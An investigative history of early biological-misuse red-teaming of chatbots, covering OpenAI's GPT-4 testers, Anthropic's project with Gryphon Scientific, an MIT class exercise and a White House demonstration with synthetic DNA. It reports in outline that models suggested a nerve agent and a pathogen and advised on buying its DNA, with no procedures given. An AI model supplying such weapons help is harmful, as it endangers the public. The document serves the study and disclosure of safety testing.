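A contributions list is more informative because it ties names to tasks. Many scientific journals describe each author's work using CRediT, a standard set of fourteen roles. One of these, "conceptualisation", covers the ideas and aims behind a study, which comes close to proposing a test. OpenAI used its own headings, none of which corresponds to that role, so its list can help identify who ran a test but hardly helps identify who thought of it.

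### The forty-one outside testers

At the end of the card, OpenAI thanks the "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" who helped test its models at early stages of development. It lists 41 people in alphabetical order, without employers, fields or dates, so readers cannot tell from the list which of them, if any, were biorisk specialists.

OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts, so at least ten are missing from its acknowledgements. Some may have asked for anonymity, which would be understandable for a specialist in biological weapons. The count may also include people whom OpenAI did not thank as testers, such as the forecasters it recruited to predict the effects of the launch. The acknowledgements also omit the Alignment Research Center, although OpenAI described the centre's tests at length and called them part of its expert red-teaming. So a person's absence from the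 acknowledgements is no evidence that they did not test GPT-4.

OpenAI also wrote that taking part was not an endorsement of its policies or its plans for releasing the model, so a name on the list is not evidence of support for OpenAI's account of the testing. The disclaimer addresses the same concern as the medical journals' advice, and it may have made some testers more willing to be named.

OpenAI seems to have left out the testers' fields because that was how it credited outsiders, not as a special precaution about weapons. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), its later credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, also lists employees under specific roles, such as "Red teaming lead", and thanks 25 outside testers without stating what any of them had tested. Three of the 25 had also tested the original GPT-4.

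The two lists do not cleanly separate outsiders from insiders. Sam Manning appears among the outside testers, among the people OpenAI thanked for comments on drafts of the card, and in the staff list, under the evaluation of economic effects. Sorting the names into "company" and "independent" therefore requires checking each person's position at the time.

OpenAI also thanks Jason Matheny, presumably the head of RAND, for commenting on a draft. He raised concerns about AI and bioterrorism in the Senate in the week before the launch, so OpenAI was in touch with at least one prominent person who worried about this risk before it published the card. But people usually comment on drafts when the tests are over or nearly so. The thanks do not show that Matheny had any contact with OpenAI in 2022, when it was choosing its fields, or that he commented on the section about weapons.

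### Looking for a biologist among the names

Public information about the testers' jobs narrows down who might have tested GPT-4 for biological risk, but not enough to identify them. In April 2023 the Financial Times briefly described 14 testers it had interviewed. All 14 are on OpenAI's list, although one, the Kenyan lawyer Boru Gollo, appears there under a longer name. They included a computational chemist, an English teacher, a specialist in online hate speech, a human rights researcher and several people who study AI. None of the 14 is a biologist or a biosecurity specialist.

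That leaves 27 names. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that some testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in nuclear warhead verification, but it did not say which testers these were, and the same passage did not mention a biologist. Looking up the professions of all 27 would not identify a biology tester, though it would probably show that some work in or near the life sciences. OpenAI also recruited healthcare specialists, so a doctor on the list may have been checking medical advice, and its biorisk tester need not have been a biologist by profession. A guess could link a real person to work on weapons that they never did.

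OpenAI described one chemistry tester, with a university affiliation, who had connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers and a commercial catalogue of chemicals. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester in New York, told the Financial Times that he had used plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to other sources, to give GPT-4 scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The field, the kind of employer and the unusual method all match, so the unnamed tester was very probably White. This identification is possible because OpenAI and White each described the method. For biology, OpenAI described neither a tester nor a method, so even a biologist who came forward would be hard to connect with any particular finding in the card.

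An employer's announcement could also identify a tester. White's university publicised his role within weeks of the launch. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) describes him as a red-teamer whom OpenAI paid to try to make the system "do something bad". A similar notice about a biologist would be stronger evidence than any inference from a job title.

### What Sarah Shoker's credit covers

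In its staff list, OpenAI put only one employee, Sarah Shoker, under the heading "Non-proliferation, international humanitarian law & national security red teaming". This is the closest OpenAI came to crediting a named person with the biological testing of GPT-4.

The heading does not mention biology, but in the card OpenAI adopted a NATO definition of proliferation that includes biological weapons, so Shoker's remit presumably included biology. However, OpenAI's technical report lists biorisk and international security as separate examples of its experts' fields, and a colleague may have dealt with the biorisk specialists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists connected Shoker's credit with the section on weapons, and the same article referred to the "researchers" who had run the proliferation tests. Either she had colleagues in this work whom OpenAI did not list under her heading, or the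 magazine used the plural loosely.

Calling Shoker the leader of the testing is also an inference. OpenAI named other people as leads, including Lama Ahmad, its "Expert red teaming & adversarial testing program lead", but gave Shoker no title. As the only person under the heading, she must have done much of the work or organised it. She is also listed among the employees who tested the model, those who worked on the card, and those who forecast how the launch might speed up competition in AI. Her field was international security. Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, a contributor profile, describes her as the head of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, whose research concerned the effects of advanced AI on global stability.

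The staff list contains errors, which limits how much anyone can infer from a missing name. OpenAI wrote that it had sorted its lists alphabetically, but among the internal testers it listed Daniel Kokotajlo and Shyamal Anadkat twice each and gave one person's first name only. It also spelled one employee's surname two ways. OpenAI could easily have left a second name off a heading too.

Even if Shoker did lead the biological testing, that would settle only part of the question, because the person who leads a test may not have thought of it. A manager may have assigned it, a colleague may have suggested it, or an outside scientist may have asked for it. In the invented Larkfield case, the consultancy asked the questions and Osei proposed the test. The credit does not show whether Shoker did what the consultancy did, what Osei did, or both.

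It is also unclear who commissioned the biology testing. Ahmad ran the expert testing programme and so probably had some say in whom OpenAI recruited. But someone else could have chosen the subjects, and OpenAI did not record who did. The staff list credits people for tasks, and the decision to include biology could have been made in a meeting and gone uncredited.

### What the testers said

Several testers spoke publicly within weeks of the launch, though they were recalling sessions from months before. These testers or others also gave accounts much later. The table compares the accounts on three points. "Not established" means that the accounts discussed here do not settle the point.

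| Tester | Account | Subject tested | When | Who made the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Röttger | Smith, 22 March 2023 | Harmful content | Approached in autumn 2022 | OpenAI |
| Aviv Ovadya | Marketplace, March 2023 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Lauren Kahn | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 30 March 2023 | Military security and the risk of unintended conflict | Not established | OpenAI |
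| Andrew White | Financial Times, 14 April 2023 | Chemistry | Hired in 2022 | Not established, though OpenAI paid him |
| Heather Frase | Financial Times, 14 April 2023 | Help with crime | Hired in 2022 | Not established |
| Nathan Labenz | 80,000 Hours, recorded 27 November 2023 | Not established | 2022 | OpenAI |

Röttger's account is the most useful for dates. He was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute who worked on detecting online hate speech. According to *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), an interview for the news site Sifted, OpenAI approached him in autumn 2022 to test how readily GPT-4 produced harmful content. He also mentioned testers in law and chemistry. OpenAI had begun recruiting in August 2022, so it did not recruit all its experts at once, and the biorisk specialists could have joined before Röttger or well after him.

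Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, studied how military uses of AI might lead countries into conflicts that neither side wanted. OpenAI invited her to assess whether GPT-4 could increase that danger. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the later safety training. She asked it about disinformation, hacking, and corrupting the data that military systems depend on. She said, "I didn't think it was that scary."

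Two weeks later, Kahn sounded a little more concerned in the Financial Times, recalling that she had not expected such a detailed "how-to" when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems. The two statements are compatible, since a person can find an answer surprisingly detailed and still not think it dangerous. But they show how much readers' impression of a tester depends on which remark a reporter prints.

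Kahn's interview gives no independent support to the card's claim that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in its report of her testing, noted that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. This may have been true only of her own sessions, and other testers may have made the comparison, or the card's comparison may have been informal.

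Labenz gave the most accounts. He co-founded Waymark, which makes AI video-editing software, and hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI. In an early episode, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he said that OpenAI had invited him as a customer and that he had then worked on the testing full-time for two months. He discussed the testing again in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers* (4 May 2023).

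He told the story again in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and people were looking for reasons. In an account recorded on 21 November and listed with The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he said his early access came through a preview programme for customers. Six days later he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and produces a podcast. The host introduced him as having done red-team work for OpenAI and dealt with its board in 2022.

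Labenz made these later recordings looking back, when listeners wanted to know whether OpenAI took safety seriously, and that could have coloured his judgement of the testing. It is less likely to have affected his account of how he came to join, on which the early and late versions agree. These versions still count as one source, because they all come from him.

Labenz said he worked full-time for two months, which comes to more than 300 hours. The Financial Times, which interviewed him, reported 10 to 40 hours per expert. That range probably describes a typical tester, but it can't show how long the biorisk specialists spent with GPT-4, which could have been a single afternoon or most of the autumn.

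Ovadya, of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University, studied the effects of AI on society and democracy. In an interview with the American public-radio programme Marketplace, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he argued that such testing needed to go further. The programme introduced him by saying that the testing had involved asking the chatbot how to build weapons of mass destruction. This described the exercise as a whole and is not evidence that Ovadya asked those questions himself.

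The other testers the Financial Times interviewed described work still further from biology. Roya Pakzad, who runs a non-profit on technology and human rights, compared answers in English and Farsi and found more invented facts in Farsi. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a California community college, tested for harm to students' learning. Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how far GPT-4 could help criminals and called for a public register of incidents involving language models.

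These accounts strengthen the case that outside testing was under way in 2022, because Röttger and Labenz were each speaking from their own experience. The case otherwise rests on OpenAI's own dates and a sentence in the Financial Times that may partly depend on them. The three testers who addressed how they were recruited all said or implied that OpenAI approached them, which fits the company's statement that it chose the fields and sought out the experts. Their accounts do not rule out an outside proposal, and none of the three was a biorisk specialist.

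### Why White's test was not the first biological one

White's account is the most vivid the testers have given, and it comes with a name, a university and a rough date. He told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, which the newspaper called "an entirely new nerve agent". He thought the model would help everyone do chemistry faster, but saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". His test concerned chemical weapons, though a historian looking for the first biological test could be tempted to use it.

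White, an outside expert whom OpenAI hired in 2022, tested GPT-4 for help with weapons, but he described his own work as chemistry. A nerve agent, as in the MegaSyn case, is a synthetic chemical. OpenAI also had GPT-4 tested for help with biological weapons before its launch, and it reported on chemical and biological weapons in one section. Readers could therefore easily conclude, mistakenly, that White carried out the first biological test in 2022.

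Press reports from the time described only chemistry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which did not name him, referred to a tester who had generated new chemical compounds. Business Insider, which based its article on the Financial Times interview, put "dangerous chemistry" in its summary. But it introduced a different error by reporting that OpenAI hired the experts to test the model over a six-month period in 2022. The Financial Times had written that OpenAI hired them "last year" and that the testing took six months. OpenAI did not start recruiting until August 2022, so if the testing lasted six months, it must have run into 2023.

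This small slip matters in a dispute over who came first. Someone who relied on Business Insider alone would conclude that all outside testing of GPT-4, including the biology testing, was over by the end of 2022, before Gryphon Scientific began its work in February 2023. The original article does not support that conclusion.

Descriptions of Kahn's expertise differ even within one article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The text describes her as a scholar of unintended conflict between countries, while the caption under her photograph describes her as one of the researchers "with expertise in proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" who tested GPT-4. A reader who saw only the caption and the headline, which refers to "WMD experts", could reasonably suppose that she had asked about pathogens, but nothing she told the magazine suggests that she did.

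### First-hand accounts of the biology

None of the testers in these accounts describes doing the biorisk work that OpenAI recruited specialists to do. Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for two months, may well have asked it about biological weapons, as may any of the 60 or so employees whom OpenAI listed as internal testers. Asking would not make any of them GPT-4's first biological tester unless they had planned the questions and someone could judge the answers.

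The silence is specific to biology. White spoke to a newspaper about a chemical weapon a month after the launch, so OpenAI's testers were evidently not all barred from discussing weapons, though the biorisk specialists may have had different terms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did try to find out what the weapons tests had involved, but the testers it contacted gave it no details.

Shoker, who worked on the section, is the closest to a first-hand witness among those who have commented. In March 2023 she wrote on Twitter that "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors", which explains why the section contains so few examples. But her comment is about how the section was written, and it doesn't show when the biological questions began, who asked them or who suggested them.

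In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a later post on its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had worked "early on" with leading experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, who had helped shape its view of the threat, its assessments of its models and its policies. If "early on" means 2022, the post supports the view that specialists influenced the testing of GPT-4 from near the start. But the phrase refers to the beginning of OpenAI's work on biological safeguards, which continued to develop long after GPT-4, so the consultations could date from after its launch. "Worked with" is also ambiguous, since it could describe experts who had pressed OpenAI to take up the subject or experts OpenAI hired after it had already decided to do so.

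## What Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific said about their project

In the first half of 2023, Anthropic had biosecurity specialists question its own model about biological misuse. Public knowledge of who was behind that work comes from three statements. Amodei described the project to senators on 25 July 2023, Anthropic published a post about it the next day, and Casagrande gave Gryphon Scientific's side in December. Together they disclosed more than OpenAI did about its biology testers, including a start month and the contractor's name. Neither firm has published the date of their first contact or the name of the person at Anthropic who made it.

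### The three statements

Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He wrote in his testimony that "over the last six months" Anthropic had worked with "world-class biosecurity experts" on an intensive study of how language models might contribute to the misuse of biology. He named neither the experts nor their employers. He reported that current models could supply some of the harder steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

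He wrote that he was giving these findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. Anthropic had recently briefed US officials and private research institutes, all of whom found the results disquieting.

His opening remarks at the hearing, given under oath, closely followed the written text. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he repeated the references to six months and "world-class biosecurity experts", again gave no names, and added nothing about dates or partners.

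In its post of 26 July, Anthropic wrote that it had spent more than 150 hours over the past six months with "top biosecurity experts", who questioned its model through a secure interface built for the purpose. It called the work a "test project" for frontier threats red teaming, its name for specialist testing for dangers to national security, and wrote as though the project had already ended. It did not name a partner or say whose idea the project was. It credited AI researchers, not biosecurity specialists, with having noted "for some time" that models might gain abilities relevant to national security, but it did not credit them with the idea of the tests.

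Casagrande wrote his statement for a forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, to which Senator Chuck Schumer had invited him. He described it as a high-level summary of what Gryphon could share publicly. Gryphon had been working with the developers of language models "since February of this year", he wrote, and Anthropic "originally approached us to red-team the models". Of the three statements, only his names both parties.

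| | Amodei | Anthropic | Casagrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
| Form | Testimony, written and spoken | Post on the company's website | Written statement to a Senate forum |
| Time of the work | The last six months | The past six months; project over | From February 2023, and continuing |
| Amount of work | An "intensive study" | More than 150 hours with experts | Several dozen questions, each asked at least ten times |
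| Outside partner | Unnamed experts | Unnamed experts | Gryphon Scientific |
| Who approached whom | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic approached Gryphon |

### How Gryphon tested the models

According to Casagrande, his team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of an attempt to make and use a biological weapon. The people who did the work had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They asked each question at least ten times, so they had at least several hundred answers to judge.

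He reported that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Anthropic wrote, more mildly, that its model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, but that it did not do so often in most of the areas the company studied.

Both descriptions can be true of the same results. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In ten attempts, a model that is right one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and a model that is right one time in five has an 89 per cent chance. A tester could therefore record a correct answer to most questions from a model that was usually wrong. How much this would help an attacker depends on whether the attacker could pick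 out the right answer, which a specialist might manage and a novice probably could not.

Gryphon also wanted to know how fast the models were improving. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. The test used more than a dozen questions "asked 10,000 times", which could mean 10,000 attempts in all or 10,000 for each question. Either number would reveal much smaller differences than ten attempts could. The simulated older models did significantly worse, and Casagrande inferred that the next generation, perhaps out within a year, would make fewer mistakes.

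Casagrande wrote that if his team had done its study in 2022, it would probably have judged the risk to be low, because the models did not then understand scientific concepts. Someone who tested a chatbot that year and found nothing alarming would have had little reason to publish, so the first tests could have gone unrecorded. But Casagrande was reasoning from older versions of the models his team had studied. OpenAI's testers already had GPT-4 in 2022, and it may have been stronger than those models.

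Gryphon later "worked with Anthropic again", this time holding workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the kinds of misuse that most needed preventing, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them. Casagrande did not date the workshops. By December Gryphon was also building evaluations, tests that a developer can repeat on each new model, for several companies. The phrase "Gryphon's work for Anthropic" may therefore refer to both the red-teaming and workshops that took place months later.

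### What the testing could not show

Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming could not show whether the models helped more than a search engine would. To find out, RAND ran an experiment with Gryphon in which teams with similar training planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational part of the plan, but not on the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. He also said many participants were unfamiliar with language models and may have used them badly.

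In July, Anthropic had gone further than its contractor, Gryphon. It wrote that, without safeguards, language models could speed up a bad actor's efforts compared with having only the internet, although it thought the effect was probably small at the time. In the same post, it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its claim rested on the judgement of people who had spent many hours with the model, not on a controlled comparison.

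### Whether Anthropic's experts were Gryphon's

Anthropic did not name its experts, so identifying them as Casagrande's team is an inference, but a strong one. The two accounts involve the same company and purpose, and nearly the same dates. Anthropic said the specialists it worked with had "decades of experience", and Casagrande described his staff the same way.

The accounts also share some more distinctive details. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded the week after the hearing, Amodei said people had misunderstood the project. He was not worried about someone asking a model for a few facts about smallpox, since those were usually on Google. He said Anthropic's experts had spent about six months studying the whole process of carrying out an attack, and the company had compared its current models with earlier ones to see the trend. Casagrande's questions also covered the whole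 process, and his team had tested older versions too. These similarities in study design are better evidence that the two accounts describe a single project than a shared concern about biological risk would be.

It is less clear whether Gryphon's staff accounted for all of the 150 hours. Anthropic could have consulted other specialists during the same months, perhaps including Esvelt, in which case Gryphon may have been the main contractor but not the only outside tester.

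The 150 hours is also not a lot of time. It is less than four weeks of full-time work for one person, or about six hours a week over half a year. Labenz, who was not a biologist, said he alone had spent roughly twice as long on GPT-4. But the figure covers time spent with the experts, and Anthropic's staff must have worked many more hours building the interface and analysing the answers. Amodei called the study "intensive", which may be a fair description of that larger effort.

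### Dating the project

Six months before 26 July 2023 was 26 January. Casagrande's "February" could mean any day from the 1st to the 28th, so the two accounts of the start date differ by between six days and about a month. But "six months" is a round figure. If it means anything from five and a half to six and a half months, the project began between about 10 January and 10 February, and only the first ten days of February also fit Casagrande's account.

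But Anthropic described the project as finished. If it began in February and ended before 26 July, it lasted less than six months. Anthropic may have rounded up, or it may have counted some of its own preparation before Gryphon's work began. Long preparation seems unlikely, because Anthropic called its work with specialists the "most important starting point" and wrote that it had first worked with them to define what information would be dangerous.

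Gryphon's biologists may not have questioned a model on the first day of work, since Casagrande may have been counting from a planning meeting or the signing of a contract. They must have questioned some chatbot, though not necessarily Claude, by the time of his White House briefing, which Bloomberg's podcast placed in April 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with that briefing.

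These three accounts come from two sources. Amodei ran Anthropic, and his testimony and the post appeared a day apart, so they count as one source on the length of the project. Casagrande could consult his own firm's records, and his "February" is more precise than Anthropic's "six months", so he cannot have based his date on Anthropic's figure. Neither man was then competing with anyone over a start date, so neither had an obvious reason to misstate it. Because they agree, the project's start in late January or February 2023 is one of the better-supported dates in the dispute.

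### The first contact

The two companies were in contact by the end of February 2023, but the date of their first contact is much less certain. They presumably had to agree on terms, confidentiality and access to an unprotected model before anyone could start, so a first approach in January or late 2022 is more likely than one in late February.

Casagrande wrote that Anthropic had approached "us", so it may have contacted him or a colleague. The word "originally" suggests that Anthropic was the first of several developers to come to Gryphon, since his statement also described work for others. His wording also implies that Gryphon did not pitch for the job.

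Contacting a firm like Gryphon is part of commissioning a test. As with OpenAI's choice of fields, the idea for the test may have come from inside Anthropic or from outside it, perhaps from a biosecurity specialist who also recommended Gryphon. Casagrande may not have known what happened inside Anthropic before it contacted him.

Matheny's Senate testimony of 8 March 2023 cannot have prompted the project, because Gryphon had already started work. Amodei cited the testimony as an example of similar concerns and did not suggest that either man had influenced the other. They could have discussed the risk privately before then, but the citation is not evidence that they did.

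Anthropic has not named the person who ran the project, but its undated policy page *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes the leader of its frontier threats red teaming as a member of its technical staff and former UK government official who was launching a new research team. The page refers to the July post, so Anthropic wrote it after the project had ended. The description probably fits very few people, but identifying the leader would not show who contacted Gryphon, just as Shoker's credit does not show who proposed OpenAI's test. The person leading the red teaming in the second half of 2023 may also not have been responsible for it at the start of the year.

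Anthropic almost certainly paid for the work, although none of the three statements mentions a fee. Casagrande was glad that the leading AI companies had "engaged" his firm, and Gryphon listed leading developers among its clients. The amount is unknown, and so is whether anyone else helped pay.

### Could Anthropic have tested Claude earlier?

Claude existed before Gryphon began its work. On the same policy page, Anthropic wrote that it had given selected researchers access to the model since 2022, before it was commercially available. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing the first version by roughly six months because the company was not sure it was safe. Claude went on sale in March 2023, so on his account a version was ready by about September 2022.

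Outsiders were therefore using Claude for at least a month, and perhaps several, before Gryphon started work. Any biological test they ran in that time would have come before Gryphon's. Anthropic offered this access to researchers interested in safety and in the effects of AI on society. They could have included biosecurity specialists as well as people who studied bias or misinformation, but the company did not list their subjects. Amodei also testified that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators, but he was discussing the risk that AI systems might escape human control.

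Judging by its July post, Anthropic probably had not run a substantial earlier project on biology. It presented biology as the trial run for specialist testing, and crowdworkers had done the earlier red-teaming it mentioned. It was also trying to recruit researchers and persuade governments that it knew how to do such testing, so it had good reason to mention any previous experience. But a few exploratory sessions in 2022, by an employee or a researcher with early access, might not have seemed worth mentioning in a post about a six-month project.

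### How much weight each statement deserves

Amodei spoke publicly and under oath within weeks of the work, and he had briefed officials who could have noticed if his account was wrong. These are good reasons to believe what he said about the study's length and general findings. But an oath protects less well against omissions than against false statements, and his omissions matter most here. He did not claim that Anthropic was the first to test a chatbot for biological risk, or that the idea was its own.

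Amodei had interests at stake. He asked Congress to require safety tests for new models and to give national security risks, including the misuse of biology, top priority. A company that had already run such tests would meet that requirement more easily than its competitors. He also acknowledged that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, which would affect Anthropic too. These interests gave him a motive to make the danger sound serious and the study sound thorough, but they seem less likely to have affected the dates he gave.

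The same motives apply to Anthropic's post, with fewer constraints, because the company chose its own words and nobody was questioning it. Readers cannot check whether the experts were "top" without their names. The hours are more believable, because Anthropic could have rounded up but had no obvious need to invent a figure that was not especially impressive. The post is most useful as evidence that Anthropic carried on a project on biology alone and made it public, and is poor evidence about what led to the project.

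Casagrande's statement was less formal than sworn testimony, and he wrote it ten months after the work began. He was also a contractor describing a client he had since worked with again, and writing that Anthropic had approached his firm made Anthropic look responsible and Gryphon look sought after. But it would have been more flattering to present himself as the person who had warned the AI companies, and he did not. Anthropic could also have contradicted him. His statement is good evidence that Anthropic made the first approach, and better evidence on that question than Amodei's sworn testimony, which did not address it.

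However, Casagrande was the only person to describe Gryphon's role on the record in these statements, and his remarks to reporters in the same period do not independently confirm his account.

### How Semafor turned one source into two

The month before Casagrande's statement, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming Claude, "according to a July blog post". This overstates the evidence, because Anthropic gave the number of hours in the post but did not name Gryphon or write that it had hired anyone.

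The reporter had spoken to Casagrande and had also read Anthropic's post, which gave the hours. She seems to have combined the two, probably correctly, and then mistakenly cited only the post. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

The combined sentence is misleading because it attributes all 150 hours to Gryphon, which neither company had claimed in public. It also makes Anthropic appear to have confirmed Gryphon's role, when the confirmation came from Gryphon's side. A historian who relied on Semafor and then found Casagrande's December statement could wrongly conclude that Anthropic and Gryphon had separately confirmed that role.

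Anthropic could have named Gryphon in the original post and later removed the name. OpenAI has changed its GPT-4 system card without marking the change, but there is no sign of such an edit here. An archived copy of the post from 2023 would show whether Anthropic made one.

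## Outside scientists' tests and the conflicting accounts of the White House test tubes

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, scientists could test a chatbot for biological misuse without asking its developer, and several did so in the first half of 2023. If any of them did this before the specialists who worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, then an outsider carried out the first biological test.

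### The classroom exercise at MIT

The best-documented outside test took place during Safeguarding the Future, a course that Esvelt taught at MIT with Michael Specter. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four students and instructors, none with graduate-level training in science, spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. Each group shared one computer and could use GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models. Esvelt conceived the study, and Specter and Emily Soice supervised it. The groups reported their findings afterward, and Esvelt used GPT-4 to help him draft the paper from their reports.

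Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots could make dangerous agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. They acknowledged that no chatbot could yet reliably guide a novice through causing a pandemic. They also called the work a qualitative exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. The participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they knew roughly what to ask about, and they could use search engines on their own devices. They may therefore have learned some of the information without the chatbots' help, and there was no comparison group to measure how much.

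This is a borderline case under the definition of a biological test because the records are limited. Esvelt planned the questioning and could judge the answers, but the paper relies on what the groups reported afterwards, so a strict reader could exclude it. Including it still seems better because the participants reported at the end of the hour and the paper followed within weeks.

Soice and colleagues did not give the date of the session, but the chatbots they listed include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in mid-March 2023, and Bard, which Google opened to the public on 21 March. Their paper appeared on 6 June. MIT Media Lab's *Spring 2023 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* lists the course on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons in the spring term, which ended in May. If the exercise was an ordinary class, it took place between late March and the middle of May.

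The chatbot exercise may have come near the end of that period. The 2024 syllabus for MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* lists the second-last meeting as "class choice or surprise", with a note beside it about an "influential result of 2023's class", presumably the chatbot exercise. If the 2023 course also had a free session late in the term, the groups may have met in early May, but one line in a later syllabus is weak evidence for that.

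OpenAI's testing certainly came before the MIT groups' testing. Its experts had questioned GPT-4 about biological weapons before the company published the results in March, and the MIT groups could not have used both GPT-4 and Bard until after that. Gryphon Scientific's biologists, who began work in February, almost certainly started before the MIT groups too.

Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023), published only ten days after the paper, mistakenly described the participants as undergraduates. MIT did list the course under undergraduate subjects, but the paper refers only to "non-scientist students" and instructors. One of its authors was from Harvard's Graduate School of Design and may have been one of those students. The reporter made this mistake with the paper freely available, so accounts of a private meeting given years later probably contain larger errors.

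### Other outside tests

Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about Aum Shinrikyo in June 2023, too late to be the first test, even if the question counts as one. Without the month he gave, a reader might date the question several months too late, because his article also mentions the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. He cited the MIT exercise as recent, so he knew that others had already tested chatbots and was not claiming to be first.

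RAND's 2023 experiment with planning teams cannot be the earliest test either. Gryphon helped run it, and Casagrande listed controlled experiments among the work his firm had done since February.

Informal questioning could easily have come before the companies' tests, but it is the kind of testing least likely to have left evidence. People could ask ChatGPT about biology throughout the winter of 2022–2023. OpenAI had given outsiders access to GPT-3 even earlier, so a biologist could have questioned a language model before the company recruited anyone to test GPT-4.

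Specialists' publications from the time give a faint indication of how common such tests were. Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues (2023), in *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?*, wrote about the dangers of AI in biology ten days after GPT-4's release. Three of the four had written the MegaSyn paper, so they were as alert to the misuse of AI as anyone outside the companies. They opened with the public's fears about chatbots (cheating students, lost jobs and disinformation), then turned to software that designs proteins. If many of their colleagues had been alarmed by what ChatGPT could explain about pathogens, the opening would probably have mentioned it. But its absence doesn't rule out a test that somebody else kept private.

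The questions Esvelt put to ChatGPT before a White House briefing are the only outside test with a named tester that could have come before Gryphon's work. Whether they did depends on which of two accounts of the briefing is right.

### Two accounts of one box

In April 2023, according to Bloomberg, Casagrande carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where many White House staff work. Bloomberg Law described the box as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, with a dozen test tubes inside. The tubes held synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Casagrande was there to brief officials on how chatbots could help people make dangerous viruses.

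Bloomberg's article explains how the box came about, in a passage that *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a blog post by a pseudonymous chemist, quoted three days after the article appeared. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his findings. To make his point, he asked Esvelt to buy the DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. Claude had also given advice on how to buy it. Casagrande then assembled the box himself.

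The New York Times gave Esvelt the main role, reporting that he "helped craft" the demonstration by asking ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It reported that he put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks.

The two accounts probably describe the same occasion. Both include Esvelt, a box of test tubes and a White House meeting in 2023. There could have been two such demonstrations that year, but it would be odd for each reporter to mention only one.

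| Point | Bloomberg (2024) | The New York Times (2026) | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude suggested the pathogen and advised on buying the DNA | ChatGPT gave instructions and outlined what to buy | Yes, if each man used a different one |
| Whose idea | Casagrande's | Not stated; Esvelt "helped craft" it | Yes |
| Who obtained the DNA | Esvelt | Esvelt, by implication | Yes; they agree |
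| Who prepared the box | Casagrande | Esvelt | Probably not |
| Who carried it | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt's | Yes, if the colleague was Casagrande |
| Date | April 2023 | 2023, "nearly three years" before the article | Yes |
| Likely informant | Casagrande, with officials who attended | Esvelt | The informants differ |

### Which differences can be reconciled

The two accounts name different chatbots, but both could be true. Casagrande told Semafor that his team had evaluated Claude "and other large language models", and he mentioned ChatGPT in the briefing. Esvelt may not have had access to the version of Claude that Gryphon was testing, but anyone could use ChatGPT. Claude could have suggested the pathogen to Casagrande's team, and Esvelt could then have asked ChatGPT what he would need to buy, though no witness has described that sequence.

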